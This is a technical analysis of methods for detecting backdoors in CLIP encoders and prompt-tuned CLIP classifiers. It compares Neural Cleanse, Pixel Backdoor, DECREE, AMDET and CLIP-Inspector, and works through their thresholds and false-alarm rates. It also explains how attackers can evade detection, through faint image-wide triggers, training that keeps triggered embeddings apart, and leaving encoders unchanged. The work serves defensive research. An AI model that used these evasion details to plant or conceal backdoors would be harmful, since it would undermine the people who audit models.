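| BadCLIP | 99.49% | 3,836 | 88.64% | 35,026 |
| Blended | 99.34% | 575 | 97.08% | 5,455 |
| SIBA | 99.52% | 2,861 | 91.18% | 25,955 |
| WaNet | 99.48% | 4,896 | 87.08% | 57,802 |

Neural Cleanse's success rates don't help detect a backdoor, because the search adjusts its penalty weight until about 99% of images are assigned to the class, even for a clean model. Pixel Backdoor's rates vary more, but those for the clean model and the WaNet model differ by less than two percentage points.

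The mask for the target class is smaller in the backdoored models than in the clean one. It is less than half the clean size for BadCLIP and about a seventeenth for Blended. Blended's trigger covers the whole image, but a mask equivalent to a solid square of 24 × 24 pixels is enough to activate the backdoor. As with WaNet on ordinary classifiers, the model seems to respond to much less than the full pattern.

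SIBA is the exception, because its trigger alters few pixels. Neural Cleanse still found a mask of 2,861, well above the 1,600 pixels the attacker changed. The search may have stopped at a poor solution, or the mask may have been unable to represent a trigger that adds small amounts to existing colours. The backdoor was also weaker than the others, working on only 63.5% of triggered images from the training classes.

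The unit of Pixel Backdoor's trigger sizes is unclear. Jindal and colleagues describe them as counts of changed pixels but label the column as an average loss, and the value for the clean model exceeds the 50,176 pixels in the image. The sizes may count each colour channel separately. If the measure is the same throughout, the models can still be compared. The size is far below the clean value for Blended, moderately below it for BadCLIP and SIBA, and only slightly below it for WaNet.

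The outlier test can miss the target class even when its mask is smaller than in the clean model, because the test compares it only with other classes in the same file, and mask sizes vary widely between classes. In the BadCLIP model, the largest mask for any other class was about 17,500. Even in the clean model, the mask for the class under examination was about 7,500 smaller than the largest.

The supplement reports distances from the largest mask rather than the median, so we can't calculate the actual index values from it. If each model had a median mask of 10,000 and a MAD of 2,500, the indices for the four targets would be as follows.

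| Attack | Mask size | Distance below the median | Index | Flagged at 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 575 | 9,425 | 2.54 | yes |
| SIBA | 2,861 | 7,139 | 1.93 | no |
| BadCLIP | 3,836 | 6,164 | 1.66 | no |
| WaNet | 4,896 | 5,104 | 1.38 | no |

With the same median, the test would detect BadCLIP only if the MAD were below about 2,080. The median and MAD here are invented, but the outcome resembles the real one on Caltech101, where Neural Cleanse identified one of the four targets and flagged no non-target classes.

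On other datasets, the problem was false alarms. The highest anomaly score that Neural Cleanse gave any class, averaged over ten datasets, was 8.87 in clean models and between 9.92 and 10.77 in backdoored ones, so a threshold of 2 is of little use. Pixel Backdoor's average for clean models was also above the threshold, at 3.20, and its average for models backdoored with WaNet was slightly lower, at 2.99. Choosing another threshold wouldn't fix this, because the AUROC was only 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor.

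### How Jindal and colleagues adapted the methods

Both methods work on any classifier for which they can compute how the output changes with each pixel, so Jindal and colleagues could run them on prompt-tuned CLIP without altering the model. They kept each method's loss function and adjustable penalty weight but changed the conditions under which the methods ran.

| Condition | Original work | Test on prompt-tuned CLIP |
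|---|---|---|
| Images for the search | Clean images from the model's own task | 1,000 unlabelled images of unrelated things |
| Classes searched | All classes (Neural Cleanse) | Up to 50, including the true target |
| Length of the search | Until convergence (Neural Cleanse); 1,000 passes over the images in the main experiments (Pixel Backdoor) | 5 passes over the images |
| Threshold | Index above 2 | Score above 2 |

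The comparison was in some respects generous to Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor. They used the same images and candidate classes as CLIP-Inspector, the detector that Jindal and colleagues propose, but made five passes over the images while CLIP-Inspector made one. Scanning 50 classes took six hours with Neural Cleanse, eight hours with Pixel Backdoor, and less than an hour with CLIP-Inspector.

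The short search may still have hurt them. Wang and colleagues observe that the first steps find an approximate trigger and most of the remaining steps refine it. An auditor who only wants a working trigger could stop early, but the outlier test depends on the exact mask sizes. If the search ends before some masks have fully shrunk, the sizes for the innocent classes will vary more, which will raise the MAD and make the target class harder to flag. Tao and colleagues ran 1,000 passes over 100 images in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which is 20 times as many image presentations as five passes over 1,000 images.

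Unrelated images could also distort the trigger sizes. A classifier for satellite photographs must assign a picture of a bicycle to one of its classes, and it may assign most unrelated pictures to the same class without any trigger. The search would then need only a tiny mask for that class, which could make it look like a backdoor's target. Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector with unrelated images and with images from the task and found little difference, but that result may not hold for methods that judge a class by the size of its trigger.

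CLIP-Inspector also had an advantage because it limits its search to changes of at most 4 levels per pixel, the same limit that BadCLIP uses. The older methods were not given this limit. The comparison is partly meant to show this advantage, since a detector that assumes the right kind of trigger ought to do better.

The experiment fairly tests how well the two older methods work on a prompt-tuned model when an auditor uses unrelated images and modest computing time. It is weaker evidence that searches for small triggers can't work on such models, because the target's mask shrank in all four backdoored Caltech101 models. Running both methods to convergence on images from the task would show how much of the failure comes from the small-trigger assumption and how much from the test conditions.

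## DECREE and AMDET: inspecting the encoders

Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor test a finished classifier one class at a time, so they can find a backdoor only if its target is one of the classes. An encoder has no classes until someone builds a classifier on top of it. DECREE and AMDET look for backdoors in the encoder itself, DECREE in image encoders and AMDET in text encoders.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, showed that a class-by-class search can miss a backdoor in an encoder when the classifier built on it has no class for the backdoor's target. They planted a backdoor in an image encoder, with a picture of the digit one as its target, and trained three classifiers on that encoder. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 for the classifier that recognised digits, just above the threshold of 2. For the classifiers of everyday objects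 and traffic signs, which had no class for the digit one, the indices were 1.23 and 1.49.

### DECREE: a small patch that makes different images alike

Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, relies on a side effect of the attack. To make every triggered image resemble the attacker's target, the encoder has to give them all nearly the same vector. Feng and colleagues measured this as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images.

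| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

An auditor can look for this collapse without knowing the target. DECREE describes a trigger with a mask $m$ and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, and searches for the smallest mask that makes the images' vectors almost identical:

$$\min\ \lVert m\rVert_1\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

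$E$ is the image encoder, and $x'_p$ is the $p$-th image in a batch of $N$ after the search has added the trigger. Because the formula doesn't depend on a class, DECREE runs one search per encoder, which took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders.

DECREE has only one mask, so it can't compare masks across classes and uses a fixed threshold instead. It divides the mask's size by the largest possible size and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. For a 224 × 224 image, this threshold is equivalent to a solid square of about 71 × 71 pixels.

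Feng and colleagues tested 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. All the triggers in this test were patches, such as a 24 × 24-pixel white square on the larger images.

| Encoders | Attacker's target | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | an image | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| Trained on ImageNet | an image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP image encoders | an image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
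| CLIP image encoders | a caption | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

The AUROC over all 444 encoders was 0.998. Feng and colleagues attribute the three misses to the captions. An attacker who targets a word uses many sentences containing it, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a blurry photo of a truck", and these pull the triggered images towards slightly different points.

The test included only strong backdoors. Where the target was an image, Feng and colleagues kept an encoder only if the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Outside this set, DECREE missed SSLBackdoor, which worked less than 10% of the time, and CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole image. Both gave a normalised mask size of about 0.23, more than twice the threshold. The CTRL result suggests that DECREE may also miss faint triggers like BadCLIP's, even in an encoder that contains a backdoor.

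An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. A mild version of this training lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 93.6%, and DECREE still detected it, with a mask size of 0.084. A stronger version raised the mask size to 0.140 and evaded detection, but the attack then succeeded only 69.9% of the time. Feng and colleagues consider that loss a serious drawback for the attacker, but someone trying to get past a camera could accept a trigger that fails three times in ten.

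### Searching for images and text together

Two other detectors search the image and text sides together. *SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) looks for an image trigger and the attacker's target text in the vector space that the two encoders share, and reports a detection rate above 92%. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) covers models that answer questions about pictures, where a backdoor may need both a patch in the image and a particular word in the question. It tries every possible answer as the target and searches for both parts of the trigger. On these two-part backdoors, it reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.6 for methods that search only one side. Its experiments don't cover CLIP, and a BadCLIP trigger has no text part to find.

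### AMDET: when one token takes over the sentence

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines text encoders, where the trigger is a word or phrase. An image search that includes the trigger might return pictures of cats regardless of the rest of the query.

A text encoder first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds markers for the start and end. It then computes a vector for each token. AMDET's starting point is the average similarity between these vectors within one sentence:

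$$\text{Sim}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is the vector that the encoder computes for token $i$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared 375 ordinary sentences with 375 that contained a trigger and found clearly higher values for the triggered sentences, typically around 0.8. They call this feature assimilation.

The AMDET paper traces this similarity between tokens to attention, the step in which each token's new vector becomes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the sentence. In ordinary sentences, most of the weight goes to the start marker. When the trigger "zzzz" is added, as in "zzzz a man with glasses", a backdoored encoder puts most of the weight on "zzzz" instead. During backdoor training, the weight on the trigger and the similarity between tokens rose almost together.

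Concentrated attention can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary sentences have it too. The paper's mathematical argument also assumes that the start marker's vector is weak compared with those of the other words, while the trigger's is not. In an invented example, two tokens each put a weight of 0.9 on a shared token and 0.1 on a different word, and the three vectors are at right angles to each other. If the vectors are equally long, the two weighted averages have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the shared token's vector is only a tenth as long as the others, the similarity is 0.45. A start marker can therefore receive most of the attention without dominating the averages, whereas a trigger with a vector of normal length determines them almost entirely.

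### How AMDET searches

Searching for the trigger as text would be hopeless for long phrases. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^k$ possible triggers of length $k$, and gradient descent can't move smoothly from one word to the next. AMDET instead inserts an adjustable vector $v$ after the start marker, where the vector of a word would normally go. It inserts the same vector into 4,000 sentences and adjusts it to minimise

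$$L(v)=L_{\text{assimilation}}+\lambda L_{\text{deviation}}+\gamma L_{\text{anchor}}$$

The assimilation term falls as the token vectors within each sentence become more alike. The deviation term is the similarity between the encoder's outputs with and without the inserted vector, so minimising it favours vectors that change the sentence's meaning.

The anchor term requires a second text encoder that the auditor trusts, such as OpenAI's official release. AMDET gives both encoders the same sentence with the same inserted vector and measures how similar their outputs are. A planted backdoor should make the suspect encoder respond differently from the trusted one. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor term, AMDET detected none of the backdoored models. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the target, but does need a clean model related to the suspect one.

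After the search, AMDET checks the inserted vector on other sentences. It reports a backdoor if all three of these conditions hold:

- The token similarity is above 0.8 in at least 99% of the sentences.
- The output has a negative cosine similarity to the original output in at least 95% of them.
- At least 80% of the curvature measurements around the vector are positive.

The last condition concerns the loss landscape, meaning how the loss changes around the vector that the search found. AMDET computes the loss on a two-dimensional grid centred on that vector. At each interior point, it measures the curvature in two perpendicular directions, given by the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Nearly all the eigenvalues are positive if the surface is a smooth bowl, because it curves upwards almost everywhere, whereas many are negative if the surface is uneven.

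Backdoored models tended to give smooth, bowl-shaped surfaces, while benign models gave uneven ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that training explicitly optimised the backdoor and so left a true minimum, which benign models lack. This explanation is incomplete because AMDET minimises the same loss over the same kind of vector in both cases, and it isn't clear why the search should reach a minimum only in backdoored models. The observed pattern therefore supports the check better than the theory does.

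### The test on 3,600 models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built 1,800 backdoored text encoders and 1,800 benign ones from three models: CLIP, LongCLIP (a version that accepts longer texts) and SigLIP (a similar model trained with a different loss). For each model, they trained the backdoored encoders to map a trigger of 1 to 15 tokens to the vector of either a target text or a target image.

| Text encoder | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per scan |
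|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text | 87.30% | 91.67% | 89.43% | 377 |
| CLIP | image | 87.74% | 90.67% | 89.18% | 336 |
| LongCLIP | text | 88.29% | 98.00% | 92.89% | 221 |
| LongCLIP | image | 87.88% | 94.65% | 91.14% | 293 |
| SigLIP | text | 100% | 79.67% | 88.68% | 386 |
| SigLIP | image | 100% | 78.66% | 88.06% | 333 |

The headline F1 of 89.90% is the average of the six F1 values. Scans took an average of about five minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

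AMDET's results depend on the architecture but hardly on the kind of target. On SigLIP, it raised no false alarms and missed about one backdoor in five. On CLIP, it missed fewer than one in ten but flagged many benign models. If the benign models were split evenly among the six rows, the first row's percentages match exactly 275 correct detections and 40 false alarms among 300 benign models, a false-alarm rate of 13%.

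Half the models in this test had a backdoor, which is far more than an auditor should expect. If one text encoder in 100 had a backdoor, scanning 10,000 encoders at the first row's rates would correctly flag 92 and wrongly flag about 1,320, so only about one flag in 15 would be right.

On CLIP, AMDET's recall stayed above 90% for triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. Recall was about 80% when the same encoder contained several triggers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors with a penalty on token similarity, to imitate an attacker who knows how AMDET works. The attacks still succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, and AMDET detected at least 96% of the models. The researchers don't report how much the penalty reduced the similarity, so it may have been too weak.

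### Backdoor-like features that nobody planted

AMDET's false alarms come from features in clean encoders that resemble backdoors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder and found a vector that behaved much like a trigger. When they passed sentences containing it to an image generator that uses this encoder, the generator produced nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the text. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that fool a clean image classifier on most inputs.

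Nothing suggests that OpenAI planted the backdoor. An ordinary user can't activate it by typing, because the search isn't limited to vectors that correspond to words. Someone who can supply vectors directly, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues did, can use it.

An auditor therefore can't treat a successful search as proof of a backdoor. The landscape check is meant to separate planted features from natural ones, but it only partly succeeds. In separate experiments on CLIP, Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of curvature values that must be positive.

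| Required share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.43% | 100% |
| 70% | 68.96% | 100% |
| 80% (the default) | 75.65% | 97.33% |
| 90% | 78.41% | 90.11% |

A stricter check removes some false alarms but begins to miss real backdoors. Even at the default setting, precision is well below the 87% in the main test. If this test used equal numbers of benign and backdoored models, that precision would mean AMDET flagged about 31% of the benign ones. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so 13% is best read as the lower of two estimates of this rate for CLIP.

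All the benign models in the main test were also made the same way, by fine-tuning on a set of photo captions. An encoder adapted to medical reports or another language would differ more from OpenAI's release, which could lower the anchor term even without a backdoor. An auditor would need to scan some benign models of the same kind before deciding how much to trust a flag.

### When the encoders are identical to the public release

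Encoder tests can't find BadCLIP's backdoor, because the attack leaves the encoders unchanged. If all the models under test use OpenAI's original encoders, such a test gives clean and backdoored models the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the test involves random choices, scores may differ between runs, but the difference is unrelated to the backdoor.

This applies to DECREE, AMDET and any better encoder test in the future. For AMDET, the failure is visible in the formula. If the auditor uses OpenAI's text encoder as the anchor, the suspect and trusted encoders are the same, so their outputs have a similarity of 1 whatever vector the search inserts. The anchor term is then constant and no longer guides the search. Without that guidance, AMDET detected no backdoors, even in text encoders that contained them.

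This conclusion is a deduction, not the result of an experiment with DECREE or AMDET. It applies only if the encoders' weights match the public release. If the provider saved the weights at a lower numerical precision, the auditor should round the public copy the same way before comparing them. A more thorough option is to discard the delivered encoders and attach the delivered context vectors and meta-network to a fresh copy of OpenAI's encoders. If the provider froze the encoders, the model will behave as before. Otherwise, the replacement removes anything hidden in them but may also make the model less accurate.

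Even if a model's text encoder has the same weights as OpenAI's, its natural features still matter, because a prompt-tuned model feeds the encoder computed vectors instead of words. Scanning the text encoder can't reveal whether a meta-network produces harmful vectors when it receives a triggered image, because that depends on the meta-network.

DECREE could be adapted to search for an image change that makes the meta-network's outputs alike. The identical-encoder argument wouldn't apply to this test, because it would examine more than the encoders. The test would still need a limit suited to faint triggers, because DECREE also has the separate weakness of favoring small patches.

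### Backdoors inherited from a poisoned encoder

Encoder tests remain useful when the weights don't match the public release, or when no trusted release exists. For example, a provider might start from a version of CLIP that a stranger fine-tuned on animal photographs and put online. If that version contains a backdoor, the provider can pass it on without knowing. Prompt tuning keeps the encoders frozen, so the poisoned weights stay in place.

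Whether the backdoor still works depends on how the new system uses the encoder. Xiang and colleagues kept each poisoned model fixed and measured how well the attack worked in several uses. Their classification tests used CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

| Attack | Classification with written prompts | New classifier on frozen image vectors | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
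| Liang's BadCLIP | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | not applicable | 0.09% |

The first three attacks survive because the backdoor is in the image encoder and both kinds of classifier rely on its vectors. Replacing only the poisoned image encoder with a clean one reduced the success of BadEncoder, ContrastivePoisoning and Liang's attack to chance. The retrieval column uses a different measure of success. Its low values show that the attacks didn't transfer to retrieval, but not that the image encoder is safe in another system.

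Xiang and colleagues don't test prompt tuning on these poisoned encoders. The closest evidence is in the two classification columns, which suggest that an image-encoder backdoor would usually survive prompt tuning, since the attack worked both with written prompts and with a newly trained classifier. However, prompt tuning moves the class vectors, and could happen to move the target's vector away from the embeddings of triggered images. The target also has to be one of the new classes for the attack to work. A backdoor that maps triggered images to "truck" is of little use against a classifier of deer and foxes, although DECREE could still find it.

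ToxicTextCLIP shows that poisoning the captions in CLIP's training data doesn't necessarily produce a backdoor that text can activate. Xiang and colleagues tried stronger settings, which raised the attack's success in its own retrieval test from 7.5% to 21.5%. But in the other text-search tests, adding the trigger to a query still made the target less likely to rank first.

They then built an attack called BadTextTower, which changes only the text encoder. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, putting the nonsense word "xbtd" before a query raised by 52.5 percentage points the share of searches that returned the target first. A system that used only the image encoder was almost unaffected, with an attack success rate of 0.17%. AMDET looks for this kind of backdoor. In a camera-trap classifier, there would be little opportunity to trigger it, because nobody types a query and the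 agency can read the class names.

The timing of a scan may matter too, since *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes encoder backdoors that stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model.

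## CLIP-Inspector: searching for a faint trigger across the whole image

Pixel Backdoor penalizes changed pixels, so it is poorly suited to finding BadCLIP's faint, image-wide trigger, and encoder tests can't detect that trigger. Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector for this kind of trigger and presented it in the Findings track of CVPR 2026. CLIP-Inspector runs the complete classifier and lets every pixel change, but limits the size of each change.

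### The search for one class

CLIP-Inspector is a form of trigger inversion, so for each candidate class $c$ it adjusts a single pattern $\delta$ so that adding it to unrelated images makes the model assign them to $c$. The images are 1,000 photographs from Open Images, a large public collection. The pattern starts with random values between −4 and +4 levels, and after each step CLIP-Inspector cuts back any value outside that range. The search goes through the images once in batches of 32, which takes 32 steps. CLIP-Inspector then adds the finished pattern to held-out images and records the share that the model assigns to $c$.

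For a batch $B$, the loss is

$$L(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\,l_k(x+\delta)\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}$$

Here $l_k$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$. The expression in brackets is the margin by which class $c$ leads the highest-scoring other class. A negative loss means that class $c$ leads on average.

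Suppose an unrelated picture has a similarity of 0.20 to "wolf", 0.28 to "deer" and 0.25 to "fox", so the margin for wolf is −0.08. If a pattern raises wolf to 0.30 and deer to 0.33, the margin rises only to −0.03, and the model still classifies the picture as a deer. The wolf similarity has risen by 0.10, but the margin loss has fallen by only 0.05.

Jindal and colleagues define $l_k$ as a cosine similarity, which would keep the loss between −2 and 2, but they report values such as −8.2. They probably divided the similarities by CLIP's temperature before calculating the loss. *ATAC* (2025), a paper on protecting CLIP from manipulated images, gives this temperature as typically 0.01. At that value, a loss of −8.2 would mean an average lead of 0.082 in cosine similarity.

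The large step size helps explain why 32 steps are enough. The search uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value to the recent size of its gradient, with a step size of 0.1. The trigger can change each colour value by at most 0.016 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so an early step can carry a value across the whole permitted range, and clipping then returns it to the limit. On CLIP's own normalised scale, the limit is about 0.06, and an early step still covers most of the range. The search is therefore mostly a choice between making each of the image's 150,528 colour values 4 levels brighter or 4 levels darker.

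### Why a planted trigger is easy to find

Finding a pattern that works on one picture is much easier than finding one that works on 1,000. For a small change, the margin of an image $x$ is roughly

$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+g(x)\cdot\delta$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient, which says how the margin responds to each pixel value. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ per value, the best pattern for this one image moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the helpful direction and gains $\varepsilon\lVert g(x)\rVert_1$. A pattern that has to serve all the images gains only $\varepsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert_1$ on average, where $\bar g$ is the average of their gradients.

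In a clean model, a change that makes a bicycle look slightly more like a wolf may do the opposite for a teapot. If the gradients of 1,000 images were unrelated and of similar size, they would mostly cancel, leaving an average about a thirtieth the size of a single gradient. In a backdoored model, the attacker has trained the classifier to respond to one pattern in every picture, so the gradients share a direction. This approximation ignores curvature, which matters in a network that sets negative values to zero, but it explains why the same short search can succeed for the target class and fail for the others.

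CLIP-Inspector averages the loss over the whole search, so the result depends on how quickly the search succeeds as well as whether it does. Suppose the loss starts at 6 and falls to −10. If it falls after 4 of the 32 steps, the average is −8. If it falls after 24 steps, the average is +2, even though both searches end with the same loss.

Jindal and colleagues give the results for five Caltech101 models. The third column below follows from the differences they report.

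| Model | Images sent to the true target | Highest share for any other class | Average loss, true target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (no true target, same class examined) | 7.5% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| BadCLIP | 94.7% | 28.5% | −8.2 |
| Blended | 99.0% | 26.3% | −11.2 |
| SIBA | 92.7% | 26.9% | −6.3 |
| WaNet | 73.3% | 22.7% | −4.6 |

The patterns that CLIP-Inspector recovers need not resemble the attacker's trigger. SIBA's trigger, which was confined to 1,600 pixels, worked on 63.5% of images from the training classes, while the recovered pattern worked on 92.7% of unrelated images. Because the search could change the whole image, it could evidently activate the backdoor more strongly than the attacker did.

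### Clean models respond to universal patterns too

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that causes a clean classifier to mislabel most images, and it can be designed to produce a chosen label. CLIP-Inspector searches for this kind of pattern, so it could wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored if the model is very sensitive to one.

These patterns can be strong. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimised single patterns against up to 64 public CLIP-type encoders and tested them on nine others, including the OpenAI encoder that Jindal and colleagues use. For the targeted attack, they added the attacker's chosen text as an extra class in each of eight datasets. Averaged over ten such texts, the patterns made the encoders assign 80.4% of images to the added class. The rate was 57.2% on ImageNet and reached 100% on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues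 note that such a pattern can be seen as a backdoor trigger that requires no tampering with training.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) created targeted patterns from much the same inputs as an auditor would use with CLIP-Inspector: one public CLIP model, a list of class names and a set of unrelated pictures. The patterns also worked on ordinary classifiers that the search had never used, with success rates of up to 92.1% on Caltech101 and 85.1% on ImageNet.

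Neither result carries over directly to CLIP-Inspector's search. Huang and colleagues allowed changes of 12 levels, three times CLIP-Inspector's limit, and took about 1,250 steps (a full pass through ImageNet) instead of 32. In the approximation above, the gain is proportional to the limit, so a 4-level pattern would shift the margin only a third as far as a 12-level one. *LAMP* (2026), which attacks models that take several images at once, also reports that success rises markedly with the limit, up to about 12 levels. However, an auditor can optimise against the model under test, whereas Huang and colleagues' patterns had to work on encoders that weren't used to optimise them.

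The nearest evidence at 4 levels comes from Jindal and colleagues. In BadCLIP models from four datasets, the patterns recovered for innocent classes sent an average of 4.62% of images to the intended class. With no pattern, each of 50 classes would receive an average of 2%. The search therefore made little difference for a typical innocent class, although one class in the clean Caltech101 model still reached 33.9%.

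Some of that 33.9% may have nothing to do with the pattern, because CLIP-Inspector counts every image classified as $c$, including any that were classified that way before the pattern was added. If a broad class already attracted a third of the images, it would reach 33% even with a pattern that had no effect. Measuring each class's share beforehand and subtracting it would correct for this.

The tight limit and short search help keep natural patterns weak. Raising the limit to look for more visible triggers would also make it easier to push images into classes that no backdoor targets. The strength of natural patterns also depends on the encoder. Huang and colleagues' untargeted patterns reduced accuracy by 75.6% of its original value on ordinary encoders, but by only 13.4% and 6.6% on two CLIP encoders that other researchers had retrained to resist changes of up to 2 levels.

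### Choosing the loss, the images and the batch size

Jindal and colleagues tested their design choices on BadCLIP models. They measured how often the recovered pattern made the model classify images as the true target class, so the results evaluate the search, not the final decision on whether a model is backdoored. They compared loss functions on ImageNet, Caltech101, UCF101 (human actions) and DTD (textures).

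| Loss | Success, true target | Standard deviation | Average success, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw similarity to the candidate class | 77.66% | 26.96 | 5.37% |
| Cross-entropy | 81.45% | 13.48 | 5.26% |
| Margin | 91.09% | 8.73 | 4.62% |

The raw similarity ignores the other classes, which is a particular weakness in a CoCoOp model because changing the image moves every class vector and can raise a rival's similarity along with the candidate's. Cross-entropy takes the rivals into account, but an image's influence on it fades as the candidate class's probability approaches 1, and at CLIP's temperature a small lead is enough to bring it close. The margin loss gives every image the same weight and always works against the strongest rival. Its ten-point advantage over cross-entropy is only suggestive, because there are just four datasets and the variation between them is large.

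Jindal and colleagues also varied the number of images and the batch size on all ten datasets. The search goes through the images only once, so both choices affect the number of steps. The step counts below, and the averages that exclude UCF101, are calculated from their figures.

| Images | Batch size | Steps | Success, ten datasets | UCF101 only | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 4 | 60% | 1% | 66.1% |
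| 500 | 32 | 16 | 89.18% | 53.2% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 | 64 | 16 | 88.5% | 18.7% | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 95.28% | 83.7% | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 75.9% | 44.0% | 79.4% |

Jindal and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images. They report a loss of 50–60% from using only 100, although their figures show a fall of about 35 percentage points. But the search with 100 images also took only 4 steps, so the test doesn't show whether the fall came from too few images or too few steps. The two 16-step searches gave almost the same average with 500 and with 1,000 images, which suggests it was too few steps. An auditor with few images could go through them several times, but the researchers say only in general terms that extra passes made no significant difference.

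The UCF101 model accounts for most of the drop at 16 steps. On the other nine datasets, halving the number of steps while keeping all 1,000 images caused a drop of less than half a percentage point. Some backdoors evidently take longer to find, and an auditor can't know in advance whether a model has one of them. A few extra passes guard against this and add little computation. Reducing the batch to a single image gives many more steps, but each step follows the gradient of only that image and may produce a pattern that doesn't work on the next one.

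Pictures from the model's own task work slightly better than unrelated ones, with an average success rate of 98.6% against 95.3%. Most of the difference comes from UCF101 (99.0% against 83.7%) and textures (89.6% against 80.4%). On the other eight datasets, the two averages are within about one point. Repeated searches may vary by at least this much, since Jindal and colleagues report 94.7% in one place and 98.2% in another for the BadCLIP model on Caltech101.

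All these tests use BadCLIP, whose trigger has the same 4-level limit as the search. They show that the settings suit this attack, but other settings might work better for a warp or a visible pattern.

### Turning the searches into a score

After searching every candidate, CLIP-Inspector has a success rate and an average loss for each class. It standardises both, which means subtracting the average over the classes and dividing by the standard deviation, and combines them:

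$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c),\qquad z_x(c)=\frac{x(c)-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}$$

The minus sign is there because a low loss is suspicious. CLIP-Inspector then standardises the combined scores in the same way:

$$z_c=\frac{S(c)-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

It flags the model if the highest $z_c$ is at least $k=2$, and names that class as the likely target.

The average of $S$ is already zero, so the second standardisation only divides by $\sigma_S$, which equals $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between success rate and loss across the classes. If the two were perfectly negatively correlated ($\rho = -1$), $\sigma_S$ would be 2 and the final score would equal the standardised success rate. The loss adds information only where the success rate doesn't predict it, for example when one of two equally successful searches was much faster.

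If an auditor has a few models known to be clean or backdoored, Jindal and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed threshold with one that maximises Youden's J (recall minus the false-alarm rate). They would use that threshold only for scans with the same number of candidate classes and images.

### Backdoors that the outlier rule can't flag

Tying the threshold to the number of classes makes sense. The limits below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

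Suppose the highest-scoring class is $d$ above the average of $n$ classes. The other deviations must add up to $-d$, and their squares are smallest when all $n-1$ of them are equal. The variance is therefore at least

$$\frac1n\left(d^2+\frac{d^2}{n-1}\right)=\frac{d^2}{n-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z_{\max}\le\sqrt{n-1}$$

CLIP-Inspector divides each class's score by a standard deviation, which an extreme class raises, limiting its own score. Even a perfect backdoor can't score above 7 with 50 candidate classes, or above 3 with 10. With four or fewer, no backdoor can reach the threshold of 2.

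Several targets make the problem worse. If $m$ classes are equally strong targets and all the others are equally innocent, each target scores

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}$$

This is at least 2 only if the targets make up no more than a fifth of the candidates.

| Candidate classes | Highest possible score, one target | Most equal targets that can still reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | none |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1 |
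| 10 | 3.00 | 2 |
| 50 | 7.00 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 200 |

These are ideal values, and differences among the innocent classes lower them. If the software computes the standard deviation by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, as some packages do by default, a five-class model can't get beyond 1.79.

A wildlife agency that wants to tell deer, foxes, wolves and bears apart would therefore get a clean result whether or not the provider had planted a backdoor. Because a prompt-tuned CLIP model accepts new class names, an auditor could get around this by adding 46 unrelated names to the four species and scanning all 50. BadCLIP's backdoor usually still sends images to its target class when the other classes weren't in its training, so the true target should stand out. Nobody appears to have tested this remedy, and it wouldn't help against a backdoor that fails when new classes are added.

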